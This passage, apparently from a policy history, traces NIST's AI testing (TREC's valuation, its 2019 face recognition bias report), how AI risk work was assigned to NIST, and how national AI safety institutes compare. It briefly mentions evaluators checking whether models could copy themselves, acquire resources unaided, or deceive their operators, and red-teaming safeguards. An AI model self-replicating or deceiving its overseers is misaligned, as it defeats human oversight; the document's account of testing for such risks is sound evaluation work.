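M is the yearly fee for membership of a data-sharing consortium, about $20,000 for a university and $200,000 for a company. N is the number of search researchers in the organisation, and R is the share of them the respondent could speak for. V is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000, and X is the number of years they had used TREC. Only P changed during the game, starting at 50 per cent and able to rise to 1,000 per cent or fall to zero. A respondent from a company with ten researchers and five years of use would first see a figure of about $4.7 million. If the respondent said no, P would drop to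 25 per cent and the figure to $2.8 million.

RTI received 404 responses, 93 of them from the United States. TREC had cost about $29 million in 2009 dollars, and American users had spent almost $1 million more on travel and fees. The organisations that responded valued TREC at $105 million. RTI raised the total to $153 million by assuming that other American organisations got the same value per dollar of research spending. It then discounted all amounts to 1991 at 7 per cent a year, which left costs of $15.9 million and benefits of $53.3 million, or $3.35 for each dollar spent. With the extrapolation, benefits were $80.7 million, or $5.07 for each dollar.

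These ratios are less exact than they look. In a bidding game the first figure tends to influence the final answer, and Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to correct for this. They recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and a professional society for search researchers, so people who had found TREC useless were unlikely to be included. Of the 93 Americans who responded, 91 had used TREC's test collections. The ratios also leave out the hours that participants spent on the tests, partly because some respondents might already have subtracted them. NIST, which runs TREC, commissioned the study. However, the ratios also exclude all benefits to ordinary people who use search engines, which could be far larger. The survey is good evidence that TREC's users valued it, but it is too imprecise to show whether each dollar spent returned two dollars or twenty.

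Rowe and colleagues measured benefits by what companies and universities saved on research or gained from doing it better, as one would expect after the 1988 law made helping industry part of NIST's purpose.

### Face recognition and the report of December 2019

NIST's face recognition tests were closer to the product testing that had caused the bureau trouble in the 1950s. Most entries came from companies that sold such software, and NIST published the results under the developers' names. It could do this because every participant had agreed in advance. NIST still added a disclaimer that naming a product did not mean recommending it.

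Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two such lists to produce a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the software declares a match if the score reaches it. Two things can go wrong:

false match rate = share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold

false non-match rate = share of comparisons of one person with themselves that score below it

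A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so neither rate means much alone. The harm from each error also depends on how the software is used. On a phone, a false non-match is a nuisance usually fixed by a second attempt, while a false match lets a stranger in. When the police search a database, a false match can lead to a false accusation. Database searches also involve many more comparisons. If one in 100,000 comparisons between strangers gives a match, a search through a million strangers will produce about ten false matches, unless the software corrects for the size of the database, as some programs do.

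In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (NISTIR 8280), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) examined whether these errors are equally common across different groups. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from American police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On the good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests the training data matter. On mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and the rates were also higher for children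 and the elderly.

False non-match rates varied less regularly between groups, usually by a factor of less than 3. Black people had the lowest rates on mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates on the border photographs, which were of poorer quality. Rates varied more between algorithms, from below 0.5 per cent to above 10 per cent. Grother and colleagues also found that several search algorithms, including some of the most accurate, had no detectable difference in false matches between groups, so the problem was not inherent in the technology.

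Most academic studies had missed the larger effect, in false matches, because they adjusted the threshold for each group until the false match rates were equal, then compared the false non-matches. Real systems use one threshold for everybody. If an agency sets it so that one in 10,000 pairs of strangers from Poland matches, and the rate for another country is a hundred times higher, one in 100 pairs from that country will match. Grother and colleagues also objected that critics of face recognition kept citing two studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Guessing someone's sex and recognising a particular person are different tasks, so those two studies lacked construct validity as evidence about face recognition.

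For the report, NIST did not look for causes, relate errors to skin tone, test images from the internet or surveillance cameras, or include the human reviewers who check a list of possible matches. It also did not say how large a difference is acceptable, noting that nobody had ever formally specified this for any biometric system. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents security companies, could therefore present the report as proof that the technology performs "far more effectively" across racial groups than people had heard, while opponents could quote the report's factor of 100.

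NIST could not forbid anyone to sell a biased algorithm, but it could change how algorithms were judged. Since 2017 it had been giving developers their results by demographic group, hoping they would fix the differences. Grother and colleagues concede that developers mainly wanted to reduce false non-matches overall, because that was the main incentive for entering. They therefore planned to report scores in a way that would push companies towards equal false match rates.

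### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

The sociologists Koch and Peterson argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that such tests changed AI research as a whole. They distinguish two ways to judge scientific work. In "organic" evaluation, researchers decide over years which ideas to adopt, weighing accuracy against simplicity, explanatory power, cost and other values. In "formal" evaluation, a central body picks one or two values and measures them. Until the late 1980s AI researchers relied on organic evaluation, and rival camps argued without settling much. Benchmarks ended many of these arguments by measuring only how accurately a system predicted the right answers. They also made it clear to newcomers what counted as progress and let funders check whether it was happening.

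Koch and Peterson think this explains much of the field's speed, but also its later uniformity. The benchmarks rewarded predictive accuracy, and after 2012 the surest way to raise accuracy was deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Other approaches, which might have produced systems that are easier to explain or use less energy, received less attention. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes their argument that when only record scores bring prestige, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". NIST's use of pooling gives their argument some support, because pooling penalises search techniques unlike those used to build the pool.

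However, deep learning was itself once unpopular. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that most machine learning researchers thought it impractical and inelegant until 2012, when a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that it took striking results on a test everyone understood to overcome the stigma. Under organic evaluation, sceptical reviewers might have kept deep learning out for many more years.

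Narrowing is also hard to tell from ordinary progress, because researchers would have dropped the older methods even in a field open to many methods if the older ones were worse. Koch and Peterson can fairly reply that "worse" here means less accurate on a benchmark, and that nobody measured the other values. But the benchmarks were only part of the cause. By their own account, deep learning won because it gained most from cheap computing and large datasets, and the technology companies that paid for both had commercial reasons to keep going. Their case is stronger for the period after 2012, when a method that already held the records had become the safe choice, than for the years when DARPA and NIST set up the tests.

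NIST's share of the responsibility is smaller still, because academic researchers changed the method as they adopted it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's money and authority with making the common task the norm in AI, and lists the components of a modern benchmark as a learning problem, a dataset split in two, a metric and a public leaderboard. There was no longer a neutral scorer, as researchers put their test sets on the internet and often scored themselves, against the advice of statisticians. Even MNIST, a famous set of handwritten digits whose name includes NIST's initials, was available for anyone to download. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says that such benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

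They worked less well as measurements. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should judge work by its ideas, cites evidence that a method's rank can depend on the choice of test set, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. A metrologist would have asked for a stated uncertainty before accepting the ranking. NIST continued to use hidden data in its own tests, and does so in a testbed it started in 2026.

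### From tasks to hazards

By 2019, NIST had decades of practice in testing AI, though hardly anyone called it safety work. The face recognition report came closest, since it dealt with errors that could get an innocent person arrested, and harmful bias later became a theme of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. But NIST says its evaluations have typically measured accuracy and robustness. They tested how well a system did a job that somebody already wanted done, and people could establish the right answer, though this sometimes meant reading 75,000 documents.

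A test for the hazards of a general-purpose system lacks most of this. If an official wants to know whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon, no transcript contains the right answer, and a malicious user could approach the subject in countless ways. NIST could also assume that it was seeing a speech system's best performance, because the team wanted the highest score it could get, whereas a company that expects restrictions on a dangerous model has a reason to prefer a low score.

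NIST's experience still made it an obvious candidate when the government later looked for an AI tester. It had already met some of the set-up costs that Pierson describes, and its staff had learned how to run contests and keep test data secret. The work's origin also comes close to the accidental start in Mahoney's definition, since Pierce's contempt for speech research and Wayne's answer to it were unrelated to the bureau's own plans. But the speech, search and face tests did not make it harder for a later government to license AI models or rewrite liability law.

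## 2019 to 2024: how AI risk was assigned to NIST

In February 2019, ten months before NIST published its report on face recognition, President Trump signed an order meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. *Executive Order 13859* (2019) gives economic growth and national security as its main reasons. It calls for technical standards and lighter regulation, and says the government should "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies" so that new industries can form. Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 180 days to produce a plan for federal work on AI standards.

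The order gives no reason for assigning the plan to NIST, but NIST was the default choice. The 1996 law had already made it the coordinator of federal standards work, and the plan had to follow Circular A-119, the White House budget office's policy on standards.

NIST responded with *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), which sorted possible AI standards by how ready they were. Vocabulary, metrics and performance testing were fairly far along, while standards for safety and risk management were "in their formative stages" and needed research first. NIST warned that a standard written too early can hold a technology back. It recommended more benchmarks and shared test facilities, and its first example of success was TREC, its own contest for search engines. It also described its tests for rescue robots, but conceded that each such test was limited to one domain. NIST was clearly building on its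 earlier work, though the order had invited this by asking for "related tools" as well as standards.

NIST left the decision about acceptable risk to the owners and users of AI systems, within existing regulations. Measurement bodies usually took this position, and it caused little trouble in 2019 because few officials were considering that AI might help a terrorist.

### Congress orders a framework

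Congress made the arrangement permanent in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The part about NIST, which appears in the US Code as *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020), amends the 1901 act that founded the National Bureau of Standards. NIST's duties on AI are therefore now in the same statute as its duty to keep the nation's weights and measures.

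In the act, Congress put guidance from NIST ahead of tests. It gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI with other public and private organisations, including the Department of Energy. The framework could not require anyone to use a particular product. The act allowed NIST to research measurement and develop benchmarks for "safety assurance", but did not require it to.

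Congress also authorised $391 million for this work from 2021 to 2025, with the annual amount rising by about 10 per cent a year from $64 million to $93.7 million. NIST gets authorised money only if Congress appropriates it in a separate law.

The text of the act doesn't explain why Congress chose NIST over another agency. When the framework came out, Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said that Congress had recognised the need for voluntary guidance and "assigned it to NIST as a high priority" (SC Magazine, *NIST risk management framework for AI issued*), but this doesn't explain the choice either. In August 2022 Congress gave NIST further duties on safe and trustworthy AI (US Code, 2022).

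Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, made the agency's case for its role when she testified to a House subcommittee in late 2022. In *Trustworthy AI*, she described NIST as a "non-regulatory agency" whose strong partnerships with companies made its guidance trusted and therefore widely used. But she told the subcommittee that accuracy scores alone could not show whether a system should be deployed, and that NIST's current efforts were only a small part of the research needed to test trustworthy AI.

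### Govern, map, measure, manage

In January 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts, NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. A hospital considering a program to find tumours on chest X-rays, for example, could use it. The framework has four "functions".

Under "Govern", the hospital decides who is responsible for the program, how much risk to accept and how to retire the program safely. Under "Map", staff write down what the program is for, which patients it will affect and how a missed tumour or a false alarm could harm them. They should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead. Under "Measure", they test the program. Under "Manage", they use the results to decide whether to deploy it, fix it or switch it off, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

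NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out what its "Measure" function involves. A hospital using a program to read scans, for example, would start with the most serious risks, choose a way to measure each, and record the risks it cannot measure. It would test the program in conditions like those of its own wards, because a program that works on the developer's images may fail on images from an older scanner. It would state the uncertainty of the results and have them checked by outsiders or by experts who did not build the program. It would also assess privacy, security, bias and environmental impact, repeat the tests while the program is in use, and check whether its metrics work well.

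A metrologist would recognise much of this, such as the stated uncertainty and the demand for repeatable tests. But the methods may also be qualitative, and the hospital should consult the people the program affects, a step that physical measurement doesn't involve. "Measure" accounts for 22 of the framework's 72 detailed items, more than any other function, and the rest are mostly about running an organisation. Tabassi compared the framework to NIST's earlier voluntary guides on cybersecurity and privacy, which it resembles most closely. The part of NIST's tradition that most shaped the document was its fairly recent practice of writing management guides, and Congress had asked for such a guide.

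NIST acknowledged that experts did not agree on reliable methods for measuring AI risk, that people can game metrics, and that laboratory results may differ from those in real use. It added that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high or low.

Under the framework, an organisation should show that a system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. The organisation sets that tolerance itself unless a law or professional rule does. Two hospitals could therefore follow the framework, get identical test results for the same program and reach opposite decisions about using it. This is defensible for X-ray software, because a hospital bears some of the consequences of its mistakes and already answers to regulators. It is harder to defend for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the victims have no say in how much risk the developer tolerates.

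### The regulator that Congress discussed

Four months after the framework appeared, a Senate judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022, had made the subject urgent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful systems, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, Altman cited the United Nations' nuclear agency as a precedent, while the psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness, compared the regulator he wanted to the Food and Drug Administration. Senators of both parties supported a federal AI agency, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

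The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, disagreed. SecurityWeek reports that she wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. Under her approach, a company that used AI to screen job applicants would have to follow rules about hiring, but nobody would need a licence to train a model.

In September 2023 the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a short framework for a law, which Congress did not enact. It proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, or models for risky uses such as face recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before release and report incidents. The body could audit companies, and people harmed by a model could sue.

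These proposals relied on testing as much as NIST did. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, approves a drug largely on the evidence of clinical trials. The designs differed in what would happen after a bad result. Under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework a company could lose its permission to operate, while under NIST's framework it would have learned something about its product. Even if governments had good reasons to begin with evaluation, those reasons would not determine whether the evaluator should have power over companies.

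### The order of October 2023

President Biden acted before Congress did, signing the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. The order states that AI must be safe and that this requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", along with policies and institutions to reduce risks before anyone uses the systems. The words "repeatable" and "standardized" would suit any careful tester, including NIST, and the passage comes well before the order names an agency to do the work. This supports the view that the White House chose evaluation at least partly on its merits.

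Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI. These included a companion to the risk framework, covering generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and guidance on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. NIST also had to begin work on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biology.

The Department of Energy had a more hands-on assignment. Within the same 270 days, it had to plan tools for testing whether a model's output posed nuclear, chemical or biological dangers, and develop safeguards against them. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it had knowledge that NIST lacked. A third department, Homeland Security, had to study how AI might help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and recommend rules to the President. The White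 House evidently thought that dealing with dangerous AI required expertise beyond measurement.

The order also contained one compulsory element. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report to the Department of Commerce on their most powerful models. Until the department set its own limits, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The two main limits fit together as follows:

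10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

The smallest reportable cluster could thus train a reportable model in under two weeks if it ran at its theoretical maximum speed.

Companies had to report the results of their red-team tests, and once NIST had written its guidance, the tests they reported had to be based on it. This would then have given NIST's advice some legal force without making NIST a regulator. But the rules did not let the department block a model over alarming results.

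### An institute two days later

On 1 November 2023 the Department of Commerce announced that it would establish a US AI Safety Institute through NIST. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) says the institute would lead the government's evaluation of advanced AI models. This went further than the guidelines and benchmarks that Biden had assigned to NIST in an order two days earlier. The order does not mention an AI safety institute, but when the Department of Commerce named the institute's first leaders, it said the institute supported the department's responsibilities under the order.

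Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, said the department would "build on NIST's long history of developing standards". Locascio said the role would expand on NIST's existing efforts in AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST to launch AI Safety Institute*. When Raimondo published the institute's strategy in May 2024, the Department of Commerce again referred to NIST's long-standing work on AI. These statements are consistent, but they come from the two officials who had just gained the institute. They also explain only why NIST was suitable, without comparing it with a new agency or with the Department of Energy, which had its own orders to build testing tools.

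The United States may well have taken the name of its AI Safety Institute, and perhaps the idea of a separate institute, from Britain. WKGC's *US establishes AI Safety Institute to lead efforts on trustworthy AI* (2023) notes that the announcement coincided with Raimondo's visit to the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and that the new office would work with the British institute of almost the same name. British influence would not explain why the United States put its institute in a measurement agency.

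Earlier assignments explain this better. NIST had written the standards plan because it coordinated standards. Its risk framework cited that plan, the 2020 act and the recommendations of a national commission on AI and security as the basis for the work. Biden asked for a companion to the framework, and when the institute opened, Tabassi became its chief technology officer. Each assignment left NIST with staff, contacts and documents that made it a more convenient choice for the next one. This fits what Pierson means by path dependence, although it is a weak case, since the Department of Energy received part of the work and Congress could still have created a licensing agency. Mahoney would probably not count it as path dependence, because the sequence began with a 1996 law that made NIST the obvious choice, and not with an accident.

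Political convenience probably mattered too. A president can give new work to an existing agency by signing an order, whereas a licensing system would have needed an act of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reports that by December 2024, groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking lawmakers to fund the institute and make it permanent, which suggests that these companies did not see it as a threat. This explanation is an inference from who benefited. No official statement from 2023 says that NIST was chosen to avoid a fight, though officials would have had little reason to publish one.

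Lawmakers compared possible hosts only after the institute existed. In April 2024, four senators led by Mitt Romney published a framework for dealing with extreme AI risks. They listed several bodies that could oversee the most powerful models: the Commerce Department, which had NIST and the export control office; the Energy Department, which had supercomputers and experience in nuclear security; a committee of several agencies; or a new agency. The senators did not choose among these options. Senator Mike Rounds gave a practical argument for NIST in the Bloomberg Government article, saying it served every part of government and might be one of the "more efficient" ways to provide technical help.

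### Was NIST the right place?

The first serious complaint came in December 2023, within six weeks of the announcement, when leading members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to Locascio about NIST's plans to fund outside research for the institute. They objected that NIST had not announced an open competition for the money, and press reports identified RAND, a think tank, as one of the intended recipients. The members also wrote that too much AI safety research had never been peer reviewed and could not be reproduced by other scientists, and that some of the field's evaluation methods lacked construct validity.

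The members were holding the institute to NIST's own scientific standards and did not ask for it to be housed elsewhere. Their letter also exposed a practical difficulty. NIST knew how to run a sound test, but much of the expertise on catastrophic AI risks was outside the government, in companies and research groups that NIST's scientists had reason to distrust. If NIST waited for that research to mature, it would have little to say about models already on sale.

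The same conflict arose inside the agency over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety. McBride recounts a March 2024 press report, based on anonymous sources, that NIST staff had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity because of Christiano's links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. The linguist Emily Bender complained that officials had directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios". Anonymous threats are poor evidence of how many employees objected, but if the report is right, some of the people who carried on NIST's tradition saw the new work as a break with it.

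McBride worried that once NIST judged particular systems, everyone with a stake in a result would have an incentive to influence it, and NIST could lose the neutrality on which the rest of its work depends. He still thought NIST was probably a good home for the institute, provided that politics stayed out of it. That condition is hard to meet. In the AD-X2 affair, the bureau's chemists did sound work but still came under political pressure because their results cost a manufacturer money.

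Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025), written after the change of government, argues for keeping the institute at NIST. Brookings argues that companies in a hurry may neglect safety, and that a public body can bring them together to agree on which risks matter and how to measure them. It recommends making the institute permanent, with well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff, and letting companies come to it voluntarily. It cites NIST's face recognition tests, which developers enter voluntarily, as a precedent.

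NIST's face recognition tests are only a partial precedent for safety testing. Software makers entered those tests to win customers, and those with weak products could stay out. A company has less to gain from a safety test, and the most worrying result may concern the model it most wants to sell. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute at NIST access to major new models before and after release. Agreeing carried little risk for them because the institute had no power to stop a release. Without that power, NIST could avoid some of the political danger that McBride described, but it was also a weaker check on companies.

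McBride judged that NIST lacked the resources for its responsibilities. It had about 3,400 employees, according to Bloomberg Government, and was best known for its work in the physical sciences. Congress had authorised $85 million for NIST's AI work in 2024, but that March it set aside no more than $10 million for the AI Safety Institute. Such a small budget would make sense if politicians cared more about having the institute than about its results, but Congress was also cutting NIST's overall budget that year.

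Several lawmakers tried to establish the institute in statute. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, tried through a spending bill in 2024, and in February 2025 he promised to try again. President Trump had already revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NIST still had a legal duty to maintain the risk framework, because Congress had written that duty into the act of 1901. The institute had no such basis in law, and it was renamed within five months.

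## 2023 to 2026: AI safety institutes inside and outside measurement bodies

Between 2022 and 2025 the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union each set up an office to study the safety of advanced AI or gave the job to an existing one. Only the American office belongs to a national metrology institute, the laboratory that keeps a country's measurement standards, which in the United States is NIST. Nearly all the other offices also began with tests, so being part of a measurement agency probably doesn't explain why the American office did.

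### Eight offices and their hosts

CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think tank brief, compares the early plans of six of the eight offices. South Korea and Canada had by then agreed to join an international network of institutes, but had announced little about their own. The American budget in the table comes from AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026), and the British one from Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column. The other sums come from CFG, and some of them paid only for setting up an office. The recent topics for Singapore, Canada and France come from short papers summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

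| Office | Host | Host's measurement heritage | First agenda | Agenda in 2026 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST | National metrology institute | Test models before and after release; research on deepfake detection and model security; standards | Assess the safety of new models; standards | $10m a year |
| Britain | Science ministry; Cabinet Office since July 2026 | None | Test for misuse, social harm, weak safeguards and loss of control; safety research; share information | Cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control | About £66m a year |
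| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | How to design and run evaluations; research into standards | Common testing practice with other institutes | – |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None | No detailed plan by September 2024 | Common testing practice with other institutes | – |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, under the media and communications agency | None | Testing; safer model design; tracing AI-made content | Testing whole systems as well as models | S$50m to set up |
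| Canada | Industry ministry | Partial, through the National Research Council | No detailed plan by September 2024 | Alignment research; what evaluators should disclose | C$50m over five years |
| France | Inria and LNE; INESIA since 2025 | Partial, through LNE | New evaluations; test facilities; recurring evaluation campaigns | Choosing tests when resources are short | – |
| European Union | AI Office, in the Commission's digital department | None | Enforce the AI Act; codes of practice; evaluate models for systemic risk | The same | €46.5m to set up |

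All six offices in CFG's comparison planned to evaluate models. Four of them, in Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, had host organizations with no background in metrology, so the habits of a measurement agency cannot be the general reason governments began with evaluation. Those habits could still be the reason in the United States, but anyone who argues this has to explain why the United States would have needed a separate reason to do what the others did.

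Britain and South Korea have national metrology institutes but gave AI testing to other bodies. Britain's is the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), and South Korea's is KRISS, which NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* lists among its counterparts. Canada's AI safety institute belongs to the industry ministry, but the National Research Council, whose laboratories keep the country's measurement standards, carries out some of the institute's projects.

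The hosts influenced the offices' other work more than their testing. The AI Office in Brussels has to enforce the AI Act, the EU's AI law, and is the only one of the six with regulatory powers. According to CFG, the Commission gave it the duties of a safety institute as an afterthought, when governments announced the network. Singapore's centre also worked on showing people where AI-generated content comes from, a natural interest for an agency that deals with media.

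Being housed in a measurement agency did not slow the US institute down either. CFG counts the days from the announcement of each office's leaders. By day 74 the US institute had hired Christiano, its head of AI safety, and by day 81 the British institute had published a progress report and recruited a research team. By day 104 the EU AI Office still had neither a chief scientist nor a head for its safety unit.

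### Britain hires its own testers

In April 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a taskforce on AI. The government gave it an initial £100 million. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both Sunak and the technology secretary, and its director came from Sunak's private office. In June the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, including one researcher with experience of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. He had paused his PhD to join DSIT in April.

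The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government" in its first progress report. It argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for dangerous capabilities, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". DARPA had wanted NIST as a referee for speech recognition for much the same reason. But the British did not turn to their measurement scientists for this role. Of the seven people on the Taskforce's first advisory board, three held senior posts in national security, two were well-known AI researchers, one was a doctor and one was an entrepreneur advising Sunak on the coming summit. The report does not mention NPL among the Taskforce's partners.

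Hogarth measured his progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from 3 to over 50 in eleven weeks, and seven weeks later the Frontier AI Taskforce put it at 150 in its second report. The figure has weak construct validity, since one person with ten years' experience counts the same as ten people with one year each. Still, a ministry that had employed a single specialist now had a team able to question companies about their models. By the following spring, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had more than 30 technical researchers.

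The partners show what the Taskforce wanted to test first. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had examined unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. The security firm Trail of Bits was to study cyberattacks. Later contracts went to Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI. According to Vigilance Security Magazine, these contracts covered the risks around current safeguards and how far AI improves people's abilities in specialised fields. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) reported 11 partner organisations, with expertise in biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models. He planned to show their research two days later, on the first day of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

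Sunak announced on 26 October that the Taskforce would become a permanent institute, according to Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) to a House of Lords committee. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) put evaluation first among the institute's three functions, ahead of safety research and the exchange of information. The institute would test whether models could help criminals with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether they could harm society, such as through biased answers and manipulation. It would also try to break models' safeguards and look for abilities that could make a model hard to control, such as deceiving its operators. By early 2024 the institute had begun testing models for harmful capabilities before companies released them.

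DSIT had three reasons for this work, all unrelated to measurement as a trade. Developers tested their own models to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests required secret knowledge about weapons that only governments had. Ministers also needed to understand the technology before they could regulate it. These reasons strongly support the view that governments chose evaluation on its merits, because DSIT had no measurement tradition to defend. However, it had just spent months building a testing team, so it had an interest in presenting tests as necessary.

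DSIT limited the institute's role in the same way as Congress and custom had limited NIST's. The institute would not regulate, declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. The American limits might be traced to 1901 or to the battery additive affair. The British had no such history, but they did depend on companies for access. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised Sunak that the Taskforce could examine their models, but no law obliged them to keep the promise, so the institute had good reason not to threaten their product launches.

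The British office has since gone through several of the changes that should help distinguish between the explanations. Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that, as CFG noted, promised binding rules for companies that make the most advanced models. Under Labour, the institute received more money, changed its name to the AI Security Institute and kept testing for weapons and cyberattacks, but its tests for social harm lost their official backing. The UK government told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that the team's work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. In 2023, however, one of the institute's four testing priorities had included biased outputs and discrimination. In a separate letter, the government said that the ministry would deal with bias through other programmes.

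In July 2026 the prime minister divided DSIT's functions among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. If an institute's host shapes its methods, this one should gradually take on the concerns of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister. Three months later the government still described the institute's work as testing and research, but that is too soon to judge.

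### What the National Physical Laboratory did instead

NPL, founded in 1900, is a year older than the American bureau. It had worked on AI for years, mostly on particular applications. It studied with European partners how far doctors can rely on software that analyses heart recordings or mammograms, and how to state the uncertainty of readings from wearable health devices. It also helped found the AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the Alan Turing Institute. One of its scientists tests how well police face recognition performs for different demographic groups, much as NIST did in its 2019 report.

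NPL acknowledges that a metrology institute might struggle with frontier AI. It says that scientific thoroughness makes it hard for these institutes to work at the speed of AI developers, and that they have far less money and staff than technology companies. Most also lack expertise in the social effects of AI, which NPL finds prominent in NIST's risk management framework, so they would need partners for that work. NPL thinks the continuing certification of AI systems is probably a job for others too. These limits may explain why the prime minister, who wanted to move quickly, did not turn to NPL in 2023, but NPL wrote about them later, and they are not proof that anyone considered NPL at the time.

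The government turned to NPL in January 2026, when it announced a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), shows a direct award of £10.5 million, excluding tax, for the four years from April 2026. DSIT held no competition because, for technical reasons, it saw no reasonable alternative to NPL. The centre is meant to speed up the creation of testing tools, research good practice in evaluation, help companies develop products that check AI systems, and coordinate the people working in these areas. NPL and the AI minister presented it mainly as a way to help businesses adopt AI with confidence.

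The award comes to about £2.6 million a year, or 4 per cent of the AI Security Institute's budget. The research is supposed to focus on "highly capable AI systems", so the two bodies' subjects overlap. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, an invitation to an event on 10 November 2026, promises methods for defining what a test measures and for quantifying its uncertainty. A metrologist would start with these problems, whereas DSIT's 2023 agenda starts with a list of dangers. An AI Security Institute official was due to join a panel on measurement science at the launch.

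The British government had therefore been testing frontier models for more than two years before it paid its metrologists for a centre devoted to AI. This fits the narrow claim that metrologists change how people test once a government has decided to do so. It is hard to reconcile with the broader claim that a measuring tradition leads governments to test.

### France mixes its experts

France comes closest to a middle case. Its metrology laboratory, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), maintains measurement standards and also tests products for industry. In 2024 it ran a new AI evaluation centre with Inria, the national research institute for computer science. According to CFG, the two plan to develop new evaluations, provide the facilities to run them and organise a recurring evaluation campaign, which looks a lot like the common task method.

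In early 2025, shortly before an AI summit in Paris, the government brought LNE and Inria into the national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA), a partnership of existing bodies with no separate legal existence. Two offices steer it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises. LNE contributes test methods and experience with products, Inria contributes research, and ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes knowledge of how attackers get into computer systems. PEReN, another member, is a small team of data scientists that analyses digital platforms for French regulators.

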